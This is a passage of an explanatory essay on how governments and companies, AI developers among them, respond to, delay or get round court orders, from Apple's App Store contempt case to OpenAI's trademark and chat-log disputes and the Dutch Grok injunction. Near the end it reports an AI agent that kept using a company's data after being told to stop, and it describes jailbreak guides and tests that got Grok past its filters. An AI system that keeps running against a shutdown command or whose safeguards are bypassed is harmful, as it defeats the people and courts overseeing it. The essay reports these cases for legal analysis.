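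Arkansas lost a court case over its home care algorithm and then tried to bring the algorithm back. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, would receive. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case revealed coding errors that affected people with cerebral palsy and diabetes.

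Early in 2017 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily stopped the cuts for the people who had sued, and the state's supreme court upheld his order in November. In May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not properly notified the public of the change and sought comments. Within days the department adopted the same method under an emergency rule, which does not require the usual consultation. Griffen held the department in contempt and blocked the emergency rule too. At the start of 2019 the state introduced a different system for assessing people.

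The state replaced the algorithm about two years after the lawsuit began. Like Salazar, the Arkansas officials had lost over how they made a decision, then made much the same decision again by another route. But Griffen found contempt within weeks, while people's care was still at stake, whereas Feldman did so after the drilling suspension had ended. Griffen's ruling allowed the state to use an algorithm for home care again if it consulted the public first, so people who win on procedure may have to challenge the next system on its merits.

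The Dutch government complied much faster. Its System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on work, benefits, taxes and housing to select people for fraud investigations, and officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued in March 2018. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life and had no binding force, partly because the state would not reveal how the system assessed risk. The government stopped using SyRI and decided that spring not to appeal.

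It also sent parliament a bill that let public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool data in partnerships against crime and fraud. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". The nickname is a little unfair, because officials had been drafting the bill before the ruling and it named the partnerships that could share data. Parliament took four years to pass it, and the law came into force in 2025. The government fully complied with the judgment but remained interested in combining people's records to find suspects. When a court strikes down a law for having too few safeguards, parliament can still pass another with more.

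In the most recent case, the automated decision was made before any judge reviewed it. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds research in subjects such as history, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Government staff had pasted descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to begin with yes or no and keep its answer under 120 characters. It classed a study of whaling as DEI. According to Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's account of the case, the staff did not define DEI or look at the applications.

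Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026 without a trial. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination, and she answered that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating" a tool it had chosen. She noted that there was no example of a person disagreeing with the model's reasoning and choosing differently. The government had at first failed to hand over records of how its staff used ChatGPT, and those records later showed that it had misinformed the court. They also let her reconstruct how the staff had made their decisions, which would have been much harder if officials had sorted the grants without leaving a written record.

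The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. Staff had used ChatGPT for a single sorting exercise, so there was no continuing program for a judge to stop, as there had been in Arkansas and the Netherlands. Grant holders needed their money, and a year is a long time for a research project to survive without it. OpenAI was not a party to the case, and the judgment did not require it to do anything.

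## How do companies delay, weaken or get round court orders?

Arkansas officials lost a case over their home care algorithm and brought the same method back within days. Apple responded to a court order more slowly and with far more planning. A judge later obtained many of its internal papers, which show how its managers decided what to do.

### Apple and the payment links

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. Apple took a commission, usually 30%, on digital goods bought inside iPhone apps, and it barred developers from pointing customers to other ways of paying. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that this ban broke California's unfair competition law. On 10 September 2021 she ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from adding "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to outside payment pages. Her order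 was 75 words long and did not mention commissions.

Both sides appealed. The Ninth Circuit paused the order in December 2021 and upheld it in April 2023. In January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the order took effect the next day.

Apple's managers used the wait to plan. The Ninth Circuit's later opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), describes two proposals they compared in May 2023. The first would have charged no commission on purchases made through a link but restricted what links could say, how they looked and where they appeared. The second would have dropped most of the restrictions and charged a 27% commission. Apple combined the 27% commission with the restrictions from the first proposal.

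Apple arrived at the 27% commission by taking 3 percentage points off its usual 30% for the cost of handling payments. It knew that developers would pay more than 3% to process payments themselves, so a developer who used a link would keep less of each sale than before. Some customers would also give up on the way to an outside website, which Apple called "breakage", and it calculated how much breakage would make links not worth offering. By a rough calculation, a developer that paid 3% for processing and no commission could lose about 28% of its buyers on the way and still earn as much as through Apple's system. With the 27% commission added, it would be worse off if it lost even one buyer.

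The restrictions made it likely that many would. A developer could show its link only once, and not on any page where people were already buying through Apple. It had to use one of five templates, and its "button" could have no visible shape around it. The link could not log customers in to their accounts. Anyone who tapped it saw a warning that Apple could not vouch for their privacy or security if they paid on an outside website. Apple staff had discussed how to make this screen "scarier". Gonzalez Rogers later found no evidence that any developer had used a link and paid the 27%.

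### The contempt finding and the narrower remedy

Apple put the plan into effect on 16 January 2024 and told the court that it had complied. Two months later, Epic asked the judge to enforce her order. She held six days of hearings in May and came to suspect that Apple was hiding how it had made its decision, so she ordered it to hand over all its documents on the subject. Apple claimed that lawyer-client privilege protected many of them, then withdrew or lost most of those claims. The hearings did not resume until February 2025. Disputes over documents can take as long as appeals, as they have in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI.

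The documents undermined Apple's claim that it had based its commission on a report by outside consultants. The report was dated January 2024, but Apple appeared to have chosen the rate in July 2023. Gonzalez Rogers called its reliance on the report "a sham". On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt, barred it from charging any commission on purchases made outside an app, and struck down its restrictions on links. She also referred the company and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

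The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple on 11 December 2025. It reasoned that "prohibiting" something can include severely hindering it, which a high enough commission does. It compared Apple to the state of Maryland, which had tried to tax a national bank that it had no power to ban. The judges found that the invisible buttons and the fixed wording violated the text of the order. Even assuming that the other restrictions on links complied with the text, the judges held that these restrictions violated its "spirit", because Apple had designed them to defeat the order.

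But they also ruled that the permanent ban on commissions went too far. Apple could never end it by obeying, so it looked more like criminal contempt than civil. They told Gonzalez Rogers to let Apple charge for the necessary costs of handling the links, plus some compensation for the technology it uses to handle them. Until she approves a figure, Apple can charge nothing.

### What the delay was worth

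| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals before the order took effect | 10 September 2021 to 17 January 2024 | 28 months |
| Apple's plan in force, up to the contempt finding | 17 January 2024 to 30 April 2025 | 15 months |
| Appeal against the contempt finding | 30 April to 11 December 2025 | 7 months |
| Request for a rehearing and petition to the Supreme Court | 11 December 2025 to 30 June 2026 | 6½ months |
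| Wait for the Supreme Court hearing | 30 June 2026 to 11 January 2027 | 6½ months |

Apple therefore kept its old income for almost 44 months after losing. Lawful appeals account for nearly two-thirds of that time, and the compliance plan for the rest.

Those months are hard to value in dollars because nobody knows how many purchases would have moved to developers' own websites. The Ninth Circuit thought Epic's losses were probably impossible to calculate for the same reason. But Apple kept up to $30 of every $100 in purchases that would have moved, when it might otherwise have earned a much smaller fee or nothing. The contempt order didn't make Apple give any of that money back.

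Delay stopped protecting Apple's commission on these purchases in April 2025, because Apple now collects none while the case continues. In *Alexander*, the Supreme Court similarly made Southern school boards carry out desegregation plans while they argued about the details.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

Apple has still tried to delay the case. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed to pause its own decision, then lifted the pause 22 days later. According to MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026), the judges said Apple had not shown that the Supreme Court was likely to take the case. Justice Elena Kagan refused a pause in May. But on 30 June the U.S. Supreme Court took the case, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), to decide only whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for breaching the "spirit" of an order that does not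 mention what the company did.

Apple went back to Gonzalez Rogers and asked her to wait for the answer before setting a commission. She refused on 11 August after an eleven-minute hearing. According to the transcript, attached to Apple's *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026), she complained that Apple had acted "to delay and delay and delay". She also said that people within Apple had recommended charging nothing and that Tim Cook, the chief executive, had refused.

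Apple replied in the application that it had only used its right to appeal, and had agreed to speed up both appeals. It argued that a pause would cost Epic nothing, since developers were paying no commission in the meantime. It also said a hearing would force it to reveal confidential costs and a proposed rate that could affect its business around the world. If that is right, Apple may gain more from protecting its commissions in other countries than it loses on American links.

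Justice Kagan paused the proceedings for about a day. When the pause ended, Apple proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. Moon (2026) reports a range of 5% to 15% in *Apple proposes taking a 5-to-15 percent cut from external App Store payments*. Apple and Epic are fighting over documents again. Levytam (2026), in *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*, reported on 26 November that Apple had until 8 December to hand over a sample of 3,200 documents it had withheld.

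The Supreme Court will hear the contempt question on 11 January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). Apple says four other federal appeals courts allow contempt only for conduct that an order's words clearly forbid. One of them is the court that cleared the Interior Department over its second drilling suspension. Epic Games (2026) replies that Apple violated the text of the order, which covers severe hindrance without listing every form it could take. Apple's *Cert Reply* (2026) treats this as an admission that the order did not expressly address Apple's conduct.

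The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2026) and three other technology groups filed a brief supporting Apple. Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft want the contempt ruling upheld (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

### Meta, the FTC and the fight over who decides

Apple also asked the Ninth Circuit to send its case to a different judge, and the court refused. Companies often argue about who should hear a case because this can delay a ruling on their conduct for years. Baltimore sued a group of oil companies over climate change in Maryland state court in 2018. The companies wanted a federal court, and the argument went up to the Supreme Court twice before they lost it in April 2023.

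Meta has used this tactic against an order that, according to its regulator, it had already broken once. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over claims that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement order barred it from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information, and required it to hire outside assessors to check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

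In July 2019 the FTC said that Facebook had repeatedly broken the agency's 2012 order. Among other things, Facebook had let apps collect data about their users' friends, even when those friends had chosen settings that seemed to prevent it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year and by far the largest privacy penalty at that time, without admitting the claims. Although the order came from an agency rather than a judge, breaking it led to a penalty in federal court. This took seven years, even though outside assessors were reviewing Facebook's privacy controls. One of their reports found that the controls were working effectively during a period when Facebook was dealing with the leak of user data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

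The 2019 settlement came with a stricter order. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with that order either, and proposed to tighten it. Meta asked a federal judge to rule that only the court could change the order. The judge decided in November that he had no power to stop the agency, and within days Meta filed a new lawsuit arguing that the FTC's procedures were unconstitutional. The six months of litigation over who had the authority to act delayed a decision on whether Meta had protected its users.

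### Selling the business for $3.50

A company that cannot escape an order may try to move its business to another company. Libre by Nexus and its parent, Nexus Services, charged immigrants for help with the bonds that got them out of detention. The federal consumer finance agency and three states sued them in 2021. After the companies had ignored court orders for years, Elizabeth Dillon, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled against them by default. On 1 April 2024 she ordered them to pay about $811 million and barred them from benefiting from former customers' information or selling the right to collect those customers' payments.

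Ten days later the companies asked her to suspend the ban so that they could sell the business. On 17 April, before she had answered, they signed a contract selling virtually everything, including customer lists and unpaid bills, to a firm called Libre Immigration Services for $3.50 plus some of the companies' debts. Dillon's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) notes that state records give 18 April, the day after the signing, as the new firm's first filing date. The companies' own lawyer said the owners wanted to get rid of their interests primarily "to avoid injunctive obligations under the order".

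The new firm then tried to join the appeal, arguing that it was now the only one with a business the order could affect. The sellers pointed to a clause in the contract that cancelled any part of the sale that broke the law. They also said they had already transferred the right to collect payments to a third company, Subversivo. One of the owners had admitted in a criminal case that he used bank accounts in Subversivo's name to hide that he controlled them.

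On 30 March 2026 Dillon held both old companies, two of their officers and the new firm in contempt. The new firm had never been a defendant, but it could be held in contempt because it knew about the order and had acted together with the defendants. She declared the forbidden parts of the sale void, ordered the new firm to destroy any customer data it held and return to customers any money it had collected, and threatened daily fines if she did not have proof of compliance by 17 April.

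The transfer failed legally, but the government waited 22 months for the ruling. Meanwhile, it had to monitor two companies instead of one, with conflicting accounts of who held the customers' records. An AI developer could try something similar by selling a model to a new firm set up by its own staff. A judge would probably treat a $3.50 sale as a sham, but would find it harder to act against a genuine buyer who paid a fair price and did not know about the order.

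The anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd had made a similar transfer after a court told it to stay 500 yards from whaling ships, moving assets to a separate organisation that carried on the campaign. The Ninth Circuit upheld a contempt finding in 2014, in the decision that created the "spirit" rule Apple is now challenging.

### Carrying on from abroad

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that reached about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019. A jury awarded WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $167 million in damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, in California, cut the award to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed, warned the order could put it out of business, and said the order did not apply to its customers.

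Meta has since asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. According to TechDefused's *A court told NSO to stop hacking WhatsApp. NSO kept hacking WhatsApp*, Meta says it caught activity linked to NSO, including test accounts on WhatsApp and attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links. These are Meta's accusations, and a contempt finding would require clear and convincing proof.

Even if Meta proves its allegations, Hamilton has limited means of enforcing her order. She can fine NSO, but the company's staff and main operations are in Israel, so collecting a fine could require the help of Israeli courts. Pegasus's customers are governments, which an American judge can rarely control. Meta could at least see suspicious activity on its own service, whereas a copyright owner would have no similar way to see a developer training a model in another country.

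### When the product changes before the order arrives

A developer can also escape the effect of an order without trying to, because it may release new models faster than courts act. Epic waited 13 months for a contempt finding after asking Gonzalez Rogers to enforce her order. An AI developer may release several models in that time, sometimes only weeks apart. By the time of judgment, the model the plaintiff tested may no longer be the latest, as happened in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

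If an order names a model that the developer has already retired, the developer can comply without changing anything. The plaintiff then has to test the new model, show that it does the same thing, and go back to court. The developer may also argue that the case is moot, meaning there is no longer a live dispute for the court to decide. American judges are suspicious of this argument when the defendant chose to stop, and normally require the defendant to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. A developer that has replaced one model with a similar one will struggle to show that. But it can still argue that the new model has different training data and filters, which might be true, and the plaintiff will need time and money to find out.

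An order naming a product can work if it comes quickly enough. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again. The dispute lasted 19 days, less time than the Ninth Circuit took in April to reverse its own pause in the Apple case. But this was a government directive, which the department could issue without a trial, and it did not publish the legal basis. A judge can act within days only on an emergency request,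 with much less evidence than at the end of a case.

A judge can instead describe the forbidden conduct and apply the ban to any model the company offers. In 1949 the Supreme Court warned that if orders were read narrowly, a defendant could invent a new plan each time a court banned the old one. Epic now makes the same argument, warning of "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. But a description that is too general is unenforceable, as the music publishers found when they asked for an order covering all their lyrics.

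If Apple wins, a plaintiff whose order does not clearly cover an AI developer's next model will probably have to ask the judge to change the order before the judge can punish anyone. Apple accepts that judges can make such changes. But each request would take time, and the developer could keep selling the new model until the judge ruled.

### The companies' case

Apple's appeals were not frivolous. Apple persuaded the Ninth Circuit that the total ban on commissions was unlawful, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear a question that the Ninth Circuit had doubted it would take. Courts can grant stays because a company that obeys a wrong order while it appeals may never recover what it lost.

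Orders can also be unclear. In a Connecticut case, a hospital had agreed not to obstruct a group of newborn specialists. Some obstetricians steered colleagues away from the group, and a judge held the hospital in contempt because it could have prevented this. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2003 because the judge had not identified a specific command the hospital had broken. An AI developer could face the same problem if a judge blamed it for what users did with its model. If a court granted Florida's request for an order to stop developing ChatGPT, OpenAI's engineers would have to guess which of their projects it covered.

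Contempt is also an unusually personal power, because the judge whose order is at issue decides whether someone broke it and what the penalty should be. Companies can reasonably ask the judge to say clearly what the order forbids before using that power.

These arguments are strongest when a company was really in doubt. In the Virginia case, Dillon explained that a company in doubt should ask the judge to clarify, change or pause the order, and wait for the answer. Apple could have asked Gonzalez Rogers whether a 27% commission was allowed before it charged one. Apple replies that it announced the commission openly, and that Epic could have asked her to amend the order instead of accusing Apple of contempt.

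They disagree about who has to go back to court when an order leaves something out. If the plaintiff has to, the company can keep earning money while everyone waits, whereas a company that has to go itself has a reason to get an answer quickly. It also seems fairer to ask the company to go first because it knows what it is planning before anyone else does, especially when, like Apple, it has already worked out that its plan would leave developers with no reason to use the links.

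## How have AI developers responded to court orders so far?

Epic Games had a court order to enforce against Apple, but Perez found that people harmed by AI systems rarely get that far. He counted how often anyone stops a harmful system, and who does it, using 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a nonprofit has kept since 2020. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every incident under rules he had written beforehand, and he settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. He set aside 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part.

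In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies stopped 58, and courts stopped 41, or about one in thirty of the 1,213. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34, and a built-in safeguard worked in 32. Most of the 41 court orders rested on public law, such as administrative or human rights claims, and only 13 on private claims such as contract or negligence.

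Perez did not count a lawsuit over a harm that had already ended, or a later patch. He was more generous elsewhere. For example, the 41 include the Robodebt judgment in Deanna Amato's case, which came a week after the Australian government had given up the method. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but the usual answer was "nothing", so even careless coders would often have agreed. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five.

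He then asked what was missing when nobody stopped a system. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but nobody had the means to make one. In 506 of those, the technology existed but no one had the legal authority to require its use. The 506 figure depends heavily on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks companies cannot reliably screen such content would class many of those cases as technical problems instead.

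The study cannot show how often companies obey court orders, because if a company ignored a judge's order to switch off a system, the incident would be recorded as one that nobody stopped. Measuring compliance requires tracking individual orders, and it makes sense to start with the least burdensome ones.

### Two names and a locked account

In November 2025 a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" for a feature of its video generator Sora, and the company renamed the feature "Characters". The new name was visible to anyone who opened the app. In February 2026 Judge Eumi Lee extended the ban for the rest of the case. OpenAI may not use "cameo", or anything confusingly similar, for any product, service or feature within Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).

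OpenAI gave up the name "io" more grudgingly. In May 2025 it announced that it was buying io Products, a hardware company founded by former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. IYO, a small maker of wearable devices, sued the next month, and Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using the "io" mark. OpenAI took the announcement off its website and said that it disagreed with the complaint, then put the announcement back up nearly three weeks after the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Ive Accused of 'Brazenly' Violating 'io' Trademark Ban* (2025) reports that IYO asked Thompson on 11 July to hold OpenAI in contempt for "brazenly" violating her order.

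The motion raised a fair question about what the order covered. A company that has bought a firm called io Products may need to name it somewhere, which is different from selling a device under that name. But the announcement was OpenAI's most prominent use of the name so far. Later events favour IYO on the main dispute but do not settle whether OpenAI was in contempt. An appeals court upheld the temporary order in December 2025. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was dropping the "io" branding for its devices, but Thompson still granted a longer injunction on 23 April. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026), which mentions no contempt finding, she saw a "red flag" in OpenAI's commitment because it seemed to last only until January 2027, about a month before OpenAI had said it might launch its first devices.

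If Thompson had accepted the promise, OpenAI could have used the name again just before it had a product to sell under it. Her suspicion seems reasonable, although OpenAI may not have had plans that far ahead. The injunction had little effect on the company because it had not yet launched a product that would need renaming.

Another order that required little of the developer concerned a single user. An anonymous woman sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to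 Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

The order required OpenAI to keep in place a suspension it had already imposed. If the woman's account is right, this still mattered because OpenAI had reversed an earlier suspension. She alleges that its automated system shut the man's account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee reviewed it the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored the account. She also says the company did nothing when she reported him. Before the order, OpenAI could have restored his account again without telling anyone. However, Kahn could not stop the man from opening another account or using another company's chatbot.

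### Song lyrics and pirated books

Anthropic has mostly settled the parts of its copyright cases that might have led to a court order against it. The music publishers asked Judge Lee to stop Claude from printing their lyrics and to stop Anthropic from training on them. In January 2025 she approved an agreement on the printing, which requires Anthropic to keep its existing filters and apply them to new models and products. Anthropic may change the filters but not make them materially weaker. If the publishers find that Claude still prints lyrics, they can write to Anthropic, which must investigate and explain what it will do. They can take any remaining dispute to the judge.

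Because the agreement covers new models, the publishers do not have to start again whenever Anthropic releases one, as a plaintiff would if an order named a single version of Claude. They also know which songs they own, so they can test Claude themselves. But the agreement sets no acceptable rate of failure, and to decide whether a filter had become "materially" weaker, a judge would first need a way to measure how well it had worked before. Anthropic gave up little by signing, since it had already built the filters and the agreement left open the more valuable question of training.

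In the book settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay far more, $1.5 billion for roughly 482,000 books. That is about $3,000 a book, around four times the legal minimum. Judge Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that the company could lawfully train on books but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the authors were heading for a trial over the library. If the jury had found that Anthropic infringed wilfully, it could have awarded up to $150,000 a book, or more than $72 billion in total.

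Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Anthropic must pay in four instalments, the last due two years after that date. Within 30 days of the final judgment, it must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, except those it has a legal duty to keep as evidence. It does not have to delete any model. The authors' lawyers can tell immediately if an instalment is late, but they are much less likely to find a leftover copy of the files, so they have to rely on Anthropic to report truthfully that it destroyed them.

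Anthropic negotiated the amount to avoid a verdict that might have been many times larger, and it could afford to pay. The payment therefore does not prove that an AI company will obey an expensive order.

### The chat logs

OpenAI's loudest complaints have been about orders to keep and hand over evidence. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the *New York Times* case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT conversations it would normally delete, including those that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI usually erased within 30 days. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall would be the most likely to delete their conversations.

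OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. Judge Sidney Stein refused in June to overturn the order. OpenAI said it was complying in the meantime, and told users that it was storing the conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, after the two sides agreed to lift it.

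OpenAI and the publishers then fought over which conversations the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million but later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI's privacy argument had some merit, since nearly all those conversations had nothing to do with newspapers. But under its proposal, the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to find the evidence against itself.

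On 9 July 2026, the *Times*, the *Daily News* and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). They claim that OpenAI "chose obstruction" over handing over datasets and logs, and that an employee's recent testimony under oath contradicts what the company had told them. A lawyer for the *Daily News* accused OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its own training data.

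These accusations come from opponents who would gain a great deal if the judge believed them, because a court that finds a party destroyed evidence can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party. Still, the dispute shows why this kind of order is hard to enforce. Storing extra text is easy for a company of OpenAI's size, but the text may help decide a case that could be worth billions. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether a search of its training data was thorough. The judge in Apple's case learned how Apple had chosen its commission only after months of forcing it to disclose documents.

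### Grok in Amsterdam

On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit pictures posted on his social network X. Many used it to undress strangers in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. In January xAI limited image generation to paying users, and X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothes.

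Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, did not think this was enough. It wrote to xAI and X on 4 February 2026, got no reply at first, and began emergency proceedings later that month. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) records a message of 6 March in which the companies' lawyers "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed such images, and a meeting between the two sides three days later. At the meeting, Offlimits said that its tests still produced such images, and the lawyers asked for the account details and exact prompts so that xAI could investigate.

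Offlimits tested Grok again that same day, after the meeting. It uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing, and Grok made one without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits also got Grok to produce images of a fictional girl who, it said, looked about 14. One was clearly sexualised but not explicit, and the judge did not decide whether it was illegal. The judge relied on screenshots that Offlimits had submitted, although Cyprus Mail quoted the foundation's director on a "courtroom demonstration".

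The companies argued that their safeguards had made it impossible to create child abuse images with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge pointed out that these positions were inconsistent. The companies had repeated the foundation's prompts and found that Grok on X refused them. This did not convince the judge, and it shouldn't have, because a model can refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time, so only repeated testing would settle the matter. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, since making such images is illegal. The safeguards they described seemed to cover X and the Grok website but not the separate app.

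The companies also argued that users made the images and merely used Grok as a tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies lost because they had not shown that their measures worked. Offlimits needed only to raise justified doubt about whether they did.

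On 26 March the judge barred xAI from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse images in the Netherlands. X's American and Irish companies may not offer Grok on X while xAI is in breach. The ban on X's American company covers only the undressing images, because a Dutch court has no power over images of fictional people that circulate outside the Netherlands. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for each day it disobeys, up to €10 million. The order applied immediately, even if the companies appealed.

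Each company also has to write to Offlimits to confirm that it has complied and explain how, or pay the same daily penalty. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that the companies had ten working days after receiving the judgment, though the English translation of the judgment gives no such deadline. This duty solves part of the problem in the chat log dispute, because xAI has to commit to a description that Offlimits can then test, though the letters do not go to the public.

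The ban's geographic reach is debatable. Offlimits (2026) says that it applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The judge did not put it that way, but blocking Dutch users would not protect a woman in Utrecht whose photograph is uploaded by a user in Texas. xAI can be sure of complying only if it stops Grok from undressing anyone in pictures.

xAI is almost certainly right that any filter will sometimes fail, and the judge made no allowance for rare mistakes. A company that made an honest effort could still owe €100,000 for a single day's violation. But xAI could be nearly certain of obeying the undressing ban if it stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people, though it would lose a feature that people use. Dutch law also lets a court reduce or cancel a penalty when a party cannot comply.

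### Did Grok change?

The largest measured change came before the judgment. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) reported that about half of the images it sampled from Grok's account on X around New Year showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. Public anger and the threat of regulatory action evidently caused much of the drop. The researchers also found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January.

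In June, more than two months after the order, *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Yet researchers told *WIRED* that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules, which is probably better evidence than xAI's own statements that the filters had some effect.

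This evidence doesn't show that xAI broke the order, which protects people who live in the Netherlands and so doesn't cover an American politician. It also doesn't show that xAI obeyed, because nobody has published a systematic test with photographs of Dutch residents. Offlimits could run such tests and claim the penalty without a new trial, although xAI could then dispute the claim before a judge. Under Dutch law, the right to collect a penalty normally lapses six months after it falls due. As of December 2026, no penalty payment or appeal ruling seems to have been made public.

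The order may have kept xAI from loosening the filters again once the anger faded, a benefit the figures would not show. xAI had other reasons for caution. According to Clubic, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million while preparing to go public. The most that all three companies could owe under the Amsterdam order is €30 million.

### An agent that kept working

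Capconvert, an American search marketing agency, accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of secretly using its confidential information to build a rival company, Signyl. Capconvert obtained a temporary order barring him from using that information, or any bot or AI agent he had developed, trained or prompted with it. Brown admitted that his agents had kept using Capconvert's data after the order. He said he had told an agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but a background process had kept running.

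A federal magistrate judge in California found on 28 July 2026 that Brown and Signyl had violated a court order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). Brown was responsible for keeping the defendants' AI agents from running, and the judge said that the distinction between his conduct and theirs "rings hollow". Brown also argued that he was a layman, but he had not asked an expert whether his shutdown would work. The judge ordered him and Signyl to show why they should not be held in contempt for the agents' actions and for resisting an examination of one of his devices.

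Typing a command was easy for Brown, but obeying the order in full could have meant losing the business, since Capconvert claims that Signyl's models were built on its data. It is therefore hard to know whether he was careless, unlucky or hoping that nobody would look. Under the ruling, the breach did not have to be intentional. A larger company would presumably have engineers who could shut an agent down properly, but it would also have many more agents, running in more places.

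The case also fits one of Perez's findings. When a way to stop a system was possible but missing, the gap was usually legal for ordinary software, but it was technical in 30 of 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision. Capconvert had a clearly worded court order, and the agents continued because a shutdown had failed. However, most of those 30 systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents like Brown's.

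### Clearview and the unpaid European fines

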